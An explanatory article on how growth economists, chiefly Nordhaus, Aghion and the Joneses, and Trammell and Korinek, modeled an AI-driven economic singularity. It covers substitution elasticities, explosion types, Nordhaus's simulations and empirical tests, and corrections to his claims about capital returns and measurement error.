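# How growth theorists modeled an AI-driven economic singularity, 2015–2021

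## Growth theory and the idea of a singularity before economists joined them

Growth theory is the branch of macroeconomics that uses mathematical models to explain why output per person rises over decades and centuries. An economic singularity is a hypothetical future in which that rise speeds up drastically because machines take over most work, including inventing better machines. Computer scientists and science-fiction writers discussed the possibility for decades before macroeconomists gave it much attention. Three works then brought it into standard growth models. William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of an acceleration in American data. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modeled automation one task at a time. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023), in *Economic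 Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey whose first version dates from 2020, put the competing models into a common framework. All three works rely on a few older concepts.

### Output, capital and technology

A production function gives an economy's output for any quantities of its inputs. The usual form is Y = A × F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labor. A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor do not explain. Economists treat it as a stand-in for technology, but because it is a residual, it also includes the effects of anything they failed to measure.

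The best-known version, the Cobb-Douglas function, is Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3). Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 26 percent, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines. If firms compete and pay each input what its last unit adds to output, the exponents are also the factor shares, so a third of national income goes to owners of capital and two thirds to workers.

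Capital accumulates when people save. Suppose A and L both equal 1, households save 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year. When K is 1, output is 1, new investment is 0.2 and wear is 0.05, so capital grows by 15 percent in a year. By the time K reaches 8, output has risen only to 2. Investment and wear are then both 0.4, so capital and output stop growing.

Lasting growth in output per worker therefore has to come from A. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output per worker grows in the long run at the growth rate of A divided by labor's share, because better technology also leads to more investment in capital. Nordhaus reports that total factor productivity in American private business grew by an average of 1.3 percent a year between 1949 and 2014. With a labor share of two thirds, that implies growth in output per worker of just under 2 percent a year.

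Actual growth has also been about 2 percent a year. American output per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, according to Charles Jones's survey *The Facts of Economic Growth*, and stayed close to a 2 percent trend throughout. Growth theorists call the steadiness of growth per person and of labor's share of income the Kaldor facts, after the British economist Nicholas Kaldor, who described them as part of a longer list around 1960. Any model of automation has to explain why two centuries of automation left the growth rate and labor's share roughly unchanged. But Trammell and Korinek call constant exponential growth a recent anomaly, because world growth accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to rule out another acceleration.

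### How easily machines replace workers

Whether capital alone can drive growth depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how much firms change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5 percent more capital per worker, σ is 0.5. Labor's share of spending then rises, because firms have not cut their use of labor enough to offset its higher price. If they use 20 percent more capital per worker, σ is 2 and labor's share falls. When σ is 1, as in the Cobb-Douglas function, the change in the input mix offsets the change in prices, so the shares stay the same.

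A production function that allows any constant σ is Y = [⅓ × K^ρ + ⅔ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where the substitution parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ. In the table, capital and labor both start at one unit, which gives an output of 1 and a capital share of one third. Capital is then multiplied while labor and technology stay fixed.

| σ | ρ | Output with 10 times the capital | Output with 100 times the capital | Capital share with 100 times the capital |
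|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.15 | 4.64 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.96 | 16 | 83% |

In the first row, capital and labor are gross complements. Output can never pass 1.5, however many machines the economy builds, because scarce labor limits it. In the last row, they are gross substitutes, and output has no ceiling. If machines could replace workers perfectly (ρ = 1), capital would not have diminishing returns. In the savings example above, an economy whose output equaled its capital stock would grow 15 percent a year forever, with no new technology.

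Economists' estimates put today's economy in the upper part of the table. Trammell and Korinek, citing a 2022 review of the evidence, take σ between capital and labor to be at most 1. The question is whether AI would change that. Nordhaus similarly argues that growth will rise, perhaps very fast, if information substitutes easily for other inputs and goods. Otherwise, he argues, even spectacular progress in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy as a whole.

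Substitution between the things people buy also matters. In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol noticed that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy while those with slow growth expand, a pattern now known as Baumol's cost disease. For example, an economy might have 100 workers, and consumers who want one hour of nursing with every manufactured good. If each worker can make one good or supply one hour of nursing, the economy produces 50 of each. If factory productivity then rises tenfold, output rises to about 91 of each, and 91 of the 100 workers are now nurses. A second tenfold improvement raises output only to 99. Further progress in the factory adds almost nothing, so growth depends on productivity in nursing. This is an extreme case because it allows no substitution between the two, but any σ below 1 eventually has the same effect.

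Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" than on what an economy does well. Charles Jones illustrates this in a later essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), by noting that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than people did in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

### Ideas and the people who look for them

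Paul Romer's 1990 model explains where the technology that drives growth comes from. It starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that once somebody has worked out a design or a formula, everyone can use it at the same time. Doubling the workers and machines can double output with existing ideas, and if the stock of ideas also grows, output more than doubles. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person.

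Early models of this kind implied that a larger research workforce would produce permanently faster growth. Critics pointed out that productivity growth had not accelerated, and that the models left out diminishing returns to research. Charles Jones proposed the standard fix in 1995, a model in which ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Suppose each doubling of technology quadruples the number of researchers needed for the next 1 percent of progress. Growth of 2 percent a year doubles technology in 35 years, so the research workforce must quadruple over the same period, growing about 4 percent a year. If the workforce stops growing, progress slows toward zero.

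In the long run, growth in living standards depends on growth in the number of people searching for ideas, and ultimately on population growth (Jones 2023, *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*). But in 2025 slides on Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, population growth accounts for only around 20 percent of American growth since 1950. Jones attributes much of the rest to rising education and a rising rate of investment in research, neither of which can rise forever. On this account, growth will probably slow unless something other than people starts doing research.

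### The singularity, and Simon's dissent

In a 1965 computing paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could do the same, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Nordhaus left out this condition when he quoted the passage fifty years later.

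In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word to machines more intelligent than humans in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected such machines within thirty years, largely because of the trend in computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted the singularity for about 2045. These writers were concerned with intelligence and the future of humanity. They did not work out what would happen to wages, saving or output, so growth theorists had little to test.

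Herbert Simon could have been that person. He was a founder of artificial intelligence and a leading economist, and in *The Shape of Automation*, published in the same year as Good's paper, he predicted that computers would within his own time be able to do anything a man could do. Robert Gray (1970), reviewing the book for a student newspaper, found it remarkable that Simon called himself a radical about technology and a conservative about economics. Simon expected productivity to keep rising without accelerating much. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he projected an average income of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. Income would thus double in twenty years, growing about 3.5 percent a year, which is fast but far short of an explosion.

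Digitopoly's *An Old Result on Automation and Wages* (2019) reconstructs Simon's reasoning about who gains from better machines. In a competitive economy, the price of a good equals what it costs to make. If that price is set at 1, the wage times the labor needed per unit, plus (1 + the interest rate) times the capital needed per unit, must equal 1. If the interest rate is 10 percent and a unit takes 0.5 of capital and 0.45 of labor, capital costs 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for labor, so the wage is 1. If automation then cuts the labor needed to 0.3 while the capital needed and the interest rate stay the same, the wage rises to 1.5 and workers receive the whole gain. Simon thought wages could fall only if new techniques needed so much more capital that interest rates rose sharply.

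The arithmetic is sound, and economists rediscovered the result in 2019. Nordhaus objects instead to Simon's assumption that capital's share of income would stay nearly constant, as one would expect with σ close to 1. A computer that can do anything a worker can do is a very good substitute for a worker, so capital's share should rise and productivity should accelerate a great deal.

An essay Simon wrote in 1960 suggests how he could hold both views. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, highlights its argument that people and machines would divide the work according to what each did relatively better. Simon assigned people flexible problem-solving, work that uses the hands and senses, and movement over rough terrain. On that view, people stay useful even beside very capable machines. But they could stay useful without remaining a bottleneck,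 and the later models depend on that distinction.

### Three things "singularity" can mean

Economists who adopted the term "singularity" used it for quite different events. Nordhaus defines it as the time when economic growth crosses 20 percent a year. He chose this threshold himself, and nothing in the mathematics changes when growth reaches it. At 20 percent, output doubles in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. An economy that settled at a constant 25 percent would have passed Nordhaus's singularity without exploding in any stricter sense.

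Aghion and colleagues define two stricter senses. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Type I occurs if, for example, the first doubling of output takes 35 years, the second 35/2 years, the third 35/3 years and so on. Growth gets faster forever, but the doubling times add up to infinity, so output doubles only finitely many times by any given date. Growth passes Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent after about a century. Type II occurs if each doubling takes half as long as the one before (35 years, 17.5, 8.75 and so on). These times add up to 70 years, by which point output has doubled infinitely often. Growth passes the threshold around year 66, about four years before output becomes infinite.

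Output cannot become infinite, so a Type II result gives a date by which some assumption of the model must have failed. It still shows how strong the feedback is before then. Aghion and colleagues read Vinge as predicting a Type II event and Kurzweil a Type I event. They note that a predicted "singularity date" can mean either the start of faster growth or the point at which modeled output becomes infinite.

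### The three works and their authors

Nordhaus, a Yale economist best known for modeling the economics of climate change, shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics with Paul Romer. He circulated his paper in September 2015 through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organization whose working papers are a common first outlet for macroeconomics. The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), came out in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in January 2021.

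Aghion, of the Collège de France and the London School of Economics, wrote the paper with Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University and Charles Jones of Stanford. It appeared as an NBER working paper in 2017 and as a book chapter in 2019. Aghion shared the 2025 Nobel prize with Peter Howitt and Joel Mokyr. He and Howitt won their share for a theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new products drive out old ones.

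Trammell and Korinek first released their survey in 2020. An early version explained the economics to technically trained readers from other fields. The NBER issued the paper in October 2023, and the authors revised it in September 2025. In the revision, they call AI "transformative" if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor that capital can drive growth on its own.

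## Nordhaus's model: when cheap computing speeds up the whole economy

According to Nordhaus, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. Writers who expect a singularity often project such trends forward, but Nordhaus objects that they don't necessarily imply anything about aggregate growth, because "the economy does not run on bits alone." People need food, which computing output cannot replace, and almost all production takes labor, energy and materials as well as information.

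Progress in one sector adds to total growth in proportion to that sector's share of the economy. If a sector with 2 percent of spending improves by 50 percent a year, it adds one percentage point to annual growth. For growth to accelerate while the sector improves at a steady pace, its share has to rise, which depends on how far people switch to what is getting cheaper. Nordhaus models this separately for what consumers buy and how firms produce, and only the production version leads to unbounded growth.

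### What consumers buy

Suppose consumers buy two goods, information and handicrafts, and firms make both from the same input. Productivity grows at rate h1 in information and h2 in handicrafts. In a competitive economy, the price of each good falls relative to wages at the same rate as productivity in its sector grows, so the price of information relative to handicrafts falls at the rate h1 − h2.

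The elasticity of substitution gives the response. When the relative price falls by 1 percent, consumers raise the relative quantity by σ percent, so the ratio of quantities grows at σ(h1 − h2). Spending is price times quantity. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts thus changes at the rate

(σ − 1)(h1 − h2).

If σ is below 1, consumers end up spending nearly all their money on handicrafts, and growth in total consumption falls toward h2, which is Baumol's cost disease. If σ is above 1, they end up spending nearly all of it on information, and growth rises toward h1. Nordhaus calls this second case "Baumol's cost euphoria".

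Nordhaus illustrates the rule with computers. In 2000 they made up about 2.0 percent of spending, and their relative price was falling by about 10 percent a year. With σ at 1.25, the spending ratio rises by 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 percent a year. After ten years the share is about 2.6 percent, close to the actual figure.

Growth rises by only 0.06 percentage points over the decade. Total consumption grows at the average of the two sectors' rates, weighted by their shares of spending. If computers improve by 10 percent a year and nothing else improves, growth rises from 0.20 to 0.26 percent. Nordhaus gives the figures as 1.20 and 1.26 percent, which fit an economy where computers improve by 11 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent. At this pace, computers would take about 155 years to reach half of all spending.

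Growth also has a ceiling, because an average of two growth rates can never exceed the higher one. It settles at h1 even if consumers end up buying only information. Nordhaus therefore says that the demand side cannot produce a singularity. It cannot produce unbounded growth, but it could push growth past his own 20 percent threshold. If productivity in the information sector grew by 30 percent a year forever and σ were above 1, total growth would eventually pass 20 percent and then level off. American consumers, however, have moved slightly the other way, toward goods whose prices fall more slowly.

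### How firms produce

The second model has one product, which people can either consume or invest. Output is Y = F(AK, L), where K is information capital, L is labor, and A measures how much each unit of capital can do. Economists call growth in A capital-augmenting progress because A multiplies only capital, and they call AK effective capital. A grows at a constant rate h, labor at a constant rate n, and households save a fixed fraction s of output. Nordhaus counts every other input, from land to ordinary buildings, as part of labor.

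Let α be the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1 percent. In a competitive economy α is also capital's share of income. Output then grows at

α × (h + growth of K) + (1 − α) × n.

Without depreciation, the capital stock K increases by sY each year, so it grows at the rate sY/K. How that rate changes over time depends on α, which depends on σ.

When σ is below 1, effective capital becomes so plentiful relative to labor that adding more hardly raises output. Capital's share falls toward zero and output growth falls toward n. Output per person stops growing even though computers keep improving at the same rate.

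When σ is 1, α stays constant, and the economy approaches a path on which capital and output grow at the same rate, g. With a constant workforce, g = α(h + g), which gives g = αh/(1 − α). If capital's share is a third and h is 10 percent, output grows by 5 percent a year, which is fast by historical standards, but growth does not accelerate.

When σ is above 1, capital's share rises toward 1 and labor gradually stops limiting production. Output approaches a fixed multiple of effective capital, Y = cAK, where c is a constant, and it grows at the rate h + sY/K. Since Y/K is now close to cA and A grows at rate h, the sY/K term grows exponentially.

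For example, with a saving rate of 20 percent, h of 10 percent and output equal to half the capital stock, growth is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 percent. Seven years later A has doubled, so Y/K has doubled too, and growth is 30 percent. It reaches 50 percent after another seven years and 90 percent after seven more. The growth rate has no upper limit but stays finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion.

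Technological progress does not speed up in the model. A improves by the same 10 percent every year, and no machine designs a better machine. The economist Robin Hanson pointed this out in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. Growth accelerates because capital makes output, part of the output becomes more capital, and each unit of capital is more productive than the last. Trammell and Korinek describe this as robots building robots, with their numbers doubling in the first year, tripling in the second, and so on. The model requires machines that can operate without workers but, unlike Good's intelligence explosion, does not require machines that do research.

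### The seventy-year simulation

Nordhaus found this result surprising, so he checked it with a numerical simulation. He held labor constant, set capital-augmenting progress at 10 percent a year and set σ at 1.25. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages grow by 200 percent a year in year 80, while capital's share approaches 100 percent. The replication files for the journal article, Nordhaus's *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), contain the spreadsheet for this simulation.

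The timing depends on where the economy starts. The table uses Nordhaus's three assumptions and adds ordinary starting values: capital earns a third of income and is worth three years of output, households save 20 percent, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth rates are continuously compounded.

| Year | Capital's share of income | Output growth | Wage growth | Return on capital after depreciation |
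|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| 20 | 46% | 7% | 5% | 18% |
| 40 | 63% | 13% | 10% | 43% |
| 60 | 83% | 28% | 22% | 114% |
| 70 | 92% | 47% | 38% | 209% |

Wages grow explosively in the model even as labor's share of income falls toward zero. Nordhaus compares what workers get to crumbs, but crumbs that are "really small pieces of the increasingly huge mountains of cake." With a constant workforce and this type of production function, wages rise in proportion to output raised to the power 1/σ, which is 0.8 here. Whenever output rises 32-fold, wages therefore rise 16-fold and labor's share halves.

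This result holds only if substitution is easy but imperfect, so that a little of the extra capital still makes workers more productive. Nordhaus also considers an economy in which information capital is a perfect substitute for unskilled workers but not for skilled ones. The unskilled wage then falls as fast as the price of information capital, so if that price drops by 10 percent a year, the wage halves about every seven years. Skilled workers stay fully employed and their wages rise rapidly.

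His historical example is the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once. Employers prized them until mechanical calculators arrived. He adds that AI might replace skilled work instead. Doctors and teachers would then compete for the jobs that remain, and all workers would end up in much the same position.

The long wait before takeoff is mostly due to setting σ at 1.25. For capital's share to rise from a third to 80 percent, the ratio of capital income to labor income must increase eightfold, from 0.5 to 4. That ratio grows with effective capital per worker raised to the power ρ, and at σ = 1.25, ρ is only 0.2. Effective capital per worker must therefore grow by a factor of 8^5, or about 33,000. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of σ.

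| σ | Required growth in effective capital per worker | Years needed from 10% annual progress alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.6 billion-fold | 229 |
| 1.25 | 33,000-fold | 104 |
| 1.5 | 512-fold | 62 |
| 2 | 64-fold | 42 |
| 5 | 13-fold | 26 |

Saving and investment shorten these times. In the simulated economy above, capital's share reaches 80 percent after about 57 years rather than 104. The times also depend heavily on the starting share. Nordhaus's K stands for information capital, which earns much less than a third of income. If its share started at 5 percent and σ were 1.25, effective capital would have to grow by a factor of about 2.5 billion, which would take more than two centuries at 10 percent a year without new investment. The 70-year figure illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about dates.

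Growth of 200 percent a year also raises the question of whether there would be enough energy and materials. Nordhaus replies that firms can in theory cut their use of resources as fast as they raise production. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, drew about 150 kilowatts, whereas a modern desktop draws about 75 watts and performs far more operations. He estimates that the energy needed per operation has fallen by a factor of roughly ten trillion.

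But the ENIAC comparison covers only computation, and nothing similar has happened with steel or food. Nordhaus's model groups energy and materials with labor, so setting σ above 1 assumes that firms can produce almost everything with very little energy or material, which the comparison does not establish.

### The puzzle about returns to capital

Nordhaus compares his results with those of John Maynard Keynes, who expected capital to become so abundant that its owners would earn almost nothing. Keynes called this the "euthanasia of the rentier", a rentier being someone who lives off investments. Nordhaus points out that this outcome occurs when σ is below 1. When σ is above 1, labor's share vanishes instead, which Nordhaus calls the "euthanasia of the laboring classes."

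However, Nordhaus begins the same passage by stating that the return on capital and real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates. In the 2015 version, he added that r > g, the condition made famous by the economist Thomas Piketty, "definitely will not hold". The return on capital is r, and the economy's growth rate is g. When r is larger, a fortune whose owner reinvests all its income grows faster than the economy. Nordhaus dropped the sentence about r > g from the January 2017 revision but kept the claim that returns fall to zero.

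Neither claim follows from the model. Capital's owners receive a fraction α of output, so each unit of capital earns αY/K before depreciation. In the accelerating case, α approaches 1 and Y/K rises without limit, so the return does too. The rise in Y/K also makes growth accelerate. If returns fell to zero, Y/K would have to fall to zero, and growth would settle at h.

The inequality between the return on capital, r, and output growth, g, also goes the other way. Once α is close to 1, r − g equals (1 − s)Y/K − h. With a saving rate s of 20 percent and a rate of progress h of 10 percent, r exceeds g whenever Y/K is above 0.125, and the gap then widens forever. In the simulated economy, r is higher than g in every year shown and more than four times as high by year 70.

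The textbook formula also implies that the return on capital rises. In lecture notes on Piketty from Queen's University (2015), the return is r = a(Y/K)^(1/σ), where a is a constant, so it rises with output per unit of capital. Capital-augmenting progress multiplies this by A^ρ, which also rises when σ is above 1. Trammell and Korinek derive the result for perfect substitutes, where the interest rate equals the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, so it rises as machines get better at building machines.

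Nordhaus gives no derivation for the claim, so we can only guess where it came from. Returns do fall to zero when σ is below 1, and he may have applied Keynes's conclusion to the wrong case. Or he may have confused effective units of capital with machines. In the simulated economy, what one unit of effective capital adds to output eventually falls by a factor of 81 and then levels off. But investors buy machines, and each machine contains more and more effective units.

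The mistake does not affect the growth result, because Nordhaus fixes the saving rate, so people in the model don't respond to the return on capital. It would matter in a model where people choose how much to save. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital accumulation can overwhelm labor's share only if the return on capital always exceeds depreciation plus what savers demand for waiting. He considers that an extreme assumption. If returns were falling to zero, the condition would fail, and people would stop investing long before takeoff.

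Rising returns make the condition easier to meet. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard preferences, people cannot cut their saving quickly enough to prevent the acceleration unless they become much less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer. Correcting the claim about returns therefore makes Nordhaus's growth result more robust.

Nordhaus observes that people ultimately own the corporations that own the capital, so average income rises ever faster even as labor's share vanishes. He leaves open who would receive the income. If returns on capital stay far above economic growth, people who own capital at the start and reinvest most of their income pull further ahead of everyone else.

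### What it means to hold σ fixed

The model represents progress in AI as a rise in A, meaning that computers do more per dollar while the ways firms can combine them with people stay the same. Nordhaus describes a different kind of change when he notes that an airline's labor productivity doubles if it goes from two pilots to one, but becomes infinite if it goes from one to none. As long as each plane needs a pilot, planes and pilots are complements, even if planes become faster or cheaper. A machine that can fly the plane ends that complementarity, which is a change in σ.

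Nordhaus says there is no reason for σ to be constant over time, and Trammell and Korinek build their survey around the possibility that AI will raise it. Hanson read the evidence at the time as putting σ below 1, in which case Nordhaus's model produces stagnation. But estimates from past data reflect how firms substituted among the machines that existed then, so they are of little help in predicting σ for machines that can do things no earlier machine could.

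This weakens one of Nordhaus's more reassuring conclusions. He expects the change to be far off and to "flash warning signals", because capital's share has to climb for decades before growth takes off. That is right if σ has been above 1 all along. If σ is 1, capital's share stays at a third no matter how cheap computing gets, so even decades of data would give no warning. The share starts to climb only when σ rises. If σ jumped to 2, the share would still take up to 42 years to reach 80 percent with 10 percent annual progress, but only about eight if effective capital per worker grew by 50 percent a year.

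Changing σ within the same production function is a problem because output can jump even when capital and labor stay the same. In the example from the previous section, an economy with 100 times its original capital produces 1.49 when σ is 0.5 and 16 when σ is 2, so raising σ from 0.5 to 2 would immediately increase output more than tenfold. Some gain is plausible, since better software could put idle computers to work. But the size of this one depends on an arbitrary choice to have both versions of the economy produce the same output when capital and labor are each one unit. If their outputs were set equal at 100 units of capital instead, there would be no jump.

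Describing what AI changes therefore takes more than the value of σ. It also requires specifying which kinds of work machines take over, in what order, and what is left for people. Nordhaus partly addresses this by listing what AI would have to do for a singularity to happen. Besides calculating and playing chess, it would have to lay hands on patients, read bedtime stories to children and choose presidential candidates. But his model doesn't distinguish between these tasks, because it treats all work as a single input.

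## Nordhaus's tests: whether an acceleration shows in the data

In the 2015 paper, Nordhaus checked his model against American data. He proposed one test of what consumers buy and six of how firms produce. He hoped others would rerun them to "keep a running scoreboard" of whether growth was speeding up. The data failed five of the seven tests. The two they passed implied that growth of 20 percent a year was about a century away.

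### What consumers spend more on

On the demand side, growth rises if consumers shift their spending toward goods that are getting cheaper. Nordhaus compared changes in price with changes in spending across consumption categories, from owner-occupied housing to food provided on farms. His data start in 1929 with 48 usable categories and include 90 in the last period.

The coefficient in this regression is 1 − σ, so it is positive when σ is below 1. For 1929 to 2012 it is 0.44, which implies a σ of about 0.56. A 10 percent rise in a good's relative price therefore went with a rise of about 4.4 percent in its share of spending. Pooling the shorter periods gives a coefficient of 0.19, or a σ of about 0.81. The main exception is the period after 1990, with a coefficient of −0.17 and a σ of about 1.17, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

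The data for information technology alone are slightly more favorable to the acceleration hypothesis. Prices in six information technology categories fell steadily, and their combined share of spending rose in every period. But three of the six lost share between 1990 and 2012. The price of video equipment, for example, fell 11 percent a year while its share of spending fell almost 2 percent a year.

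Nordhaus also used a dozen industries with reliable price data to estimate how much these shifts affect total growth. The shifts reduce consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, or by only 0.015 points when gasoline is excluded. The test therefore failed, though the effect is tiny. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus added that a single sector with rapidly falling prices could in principle come to account for all spending. An average over 90 categories could easily miss such a sector while it was small.

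### Productivity, wages and the price of machines

The model's central prediction is that productivity growth rises. Total factor productivity in American private business grew an average of 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014, and Nordhaus found a slight downward trend in the growth rate over the period. Growth picked up in the 1990s and early 2000s and then fell back, leaving the average since 1990 slightly below that of earlier decades.

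A rise in productivity would not have proved much, since it can have many causes. Total factor productivity is also an awkward measure here. If statisticians count a computer with double the speed as two computers, they record the improvement as extra capital, and it does not appear in total factor productivity. Output per hour of work does not have this problem.

Wages should accelerate too, because in the model they rise almost as fast as output. Real hourly compensation grew by 1.8 percent a year from 1960 to 1990, 2.0 percent in the 1990s and 1.1 percent from 2000 to 2013.

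Capital goods should become cheaper relative to wages at an increasing rate. Wages would rise faster and faster, and as computers made up more of the capital stock, the average price of capital would start to fall as quickly as the price of computers. In fact, the price of all private capital fell relative to wages by 1.4 percent a year from 1960 to 1990, 1.5 percent in the 1990s and only 0.5 percent from 2000 to 2012.

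Nordhaus expected quality-adjusted capital per unit of output to rise very rapidly, but it fell in all three periods. Some types of capital did surge, but they were too small a part of the total to matter. Computers, for example, rose by 21 percent a year relative to output in the 1990s, but by only 6 percent a year after 2000.

The test of capital per unit of output is the weakest of the seven because the model predicts a rising ratio only for a limited time. Output eventually becomes a fixed multiple of effective capital, so the ratio of effective capital to output must level off. In the economy simulated in the previous section, the ratio rises by about 8 percent a year for decades and then gradually stops rising. If we count machines instead of effective units, the ratio falls from the start, dropping from three years of output to about one and a half by year 32.

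The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker*, a website that reruns some of Nordhaus's tests, omits this one for a similar reason. Its economists expect certain kinds of capital to multiply first and the ratio to fall later, as each machine produces more. The test's failure in 2015 is still some evidence that the United States was not on the early part of Nordhaus's path, but a falling ratio in the future would not be evidence that the country was off the path.

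### The two tests that passed

Capital's share of income must rise toward 100 percent in the accelerating case. Nordhaus estimated that it had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by 0.47 points a year since 2000. For businesses outside farming, the increase since 2000 was 0.42 points a year.

Nordhaus counted all income other than workers' compensation as capital income, including depreciation, mineral royalties and the income of the self-employed. Citing other economists, he noted that much of the rise in capital's share might come from housing or measurement error, and he treated his estimate as an upper limit. He also looked at the military, which he considered the most advanced sector outside information technology in replacing other inputs with computing. Even there, pay had risen slightly as a share of American defense spending over two decades.

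In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. He extended the share's trend since 2000 and estimated that it would reach 80 percent in 2100, plus or minus 20 years. The calculation implies a share of about 39 percent in 2013. At 0.47 points a year, the remaining 41 points would take 87 years.

The margin of 20 years is too narrow, because starting the trend ten years earlier or later can move the date by more than a century. With the trend since 1990, which is 0.19 points a year for the whole economy, the same calculation puts the date 216 years away, around 2230.

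The other test that passed concerns the makeup of the capital stock. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, rose from 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012. At that growth rate, about 1.5 percent a year, the share would reach 80 percent around 2150. Nordhaus reports only that it would take more than 100 years.

But he took the 80 percent threshold from capital's share of income, and it doesn't obviously apply to the share of computers and software in the capital stock. The share of information-processing equipment had also fallen, from 4.5 percent in 1990 to 3.7 percent in 2012. Software and research offset that decline, but much research spending has little to do with machines that replace workers.

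Both successful tests compare sums of money, so they do not depend on how well statisticians adjust for the quality of computers. Nordhaus thought this made them perhaps the most useful tests, so a count of five failures against two successes makes the evidence look more one-sided than it was.

### What changed between 2015 and 2021

Most of the changes to the tests came in the January 2017 revision. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists the same six tests for the 2021 article.

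| Test | Result in 2015 | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts toward goods that get cheaper | Failed | Failed, but no longer a test for a singularity |
| Productivity growth rises | Failed | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed | Passed |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate | Failed | Dropped |
| Capital rises relative to output | Failed | Failed |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Passed | Passed |
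| Wage growth rises | Failed | Dropped |
| σ between capital and labor is above 1 | Not included | Ambiguous |
| Productivity surges in industries that use computers | Not included | Failed |

The test of σ is the most important addition, because the model accelerates only if σ is above 1. The published estimates Nordhaus surveyed ranged from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25. His own estimate for 1948 to 2014 was 1.08 if technology improved capital and labor equally, and 0.66 if it could persistently favor one of them. Both estimates were higher for the years after 1965, at 1.19 and 0.83. He concluded that σ was near 1 and that the data provided weak evidence, if any.

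The lower figures are more relevant to his model, in which all technological progress improves capital and none improves labor, the kind of persistent bias that the higher figures rule out. With σ at 0.66 or 0.83, the model produces stagnation. But the estimates are imprecise, and after a standard correction for errors that persist from year to year, neither version differs reliably from 1.

Nordhaus estimated σ separately for information technology, based on how its share of capital changed as it got cheaper. For information-processing equipment, σ was about 1.6 between 1929 and 2015 but only 0.7 after 2000. For software, it was still 1.25. The hardware result would make a singularity less likely, though estimates from past data are a poor guide to machines with new abilities.

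The 2017 revision uses a longer series for productivity, starting in 1890. Productivity growth rose until the 1950s, then fell, and averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014.

The replication files for Nordhaus's 2021 article include productivity spreadsheets that he last modified in August and September 2019, but the main files on consumption and the capital stock date from June 2014. His results on information technology's share of capital therefore probably still stopped in 2012, before almost all of the recent progress in AI.

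Nordhaus's conclusion hardly changed. In the opening pages of the 2021 article, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, he gives the "tentative conclusion" that the singularity is not near. He adds that the tests can provide early warning if it approaches.

### Output that the statistics miss

When Nordhaus wrote the paper, Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, was arguing that Silicon Valley had produced a productivity boom that official statistics didn't capture. Smartphones replaced cameras, maps and flashlights, and many of their services were free, so they added little or nothing to measured output.

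Nordhaus replied that most of this measurement error cancels out, because businesses bought 77 percent of information technology in 2002. If an airline uses better software to fill more seats, the improvement shows up in the airline's output, even if the statistics miss the improvement in the software. Only errors in measuring the 23 percent that consumers bought, worth about 2.5 percent of GDP, could lead the statistics to understate growth in the economy as a whole.

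He then supposed that statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10 points a year, which he considered an upper bound. He concluded that measured total productivity growth would be too low by 0.025 points. But 10 percent of 2.5 percent is 0.25 percent, ten times as much. The mistake is still in the 2017 revision.

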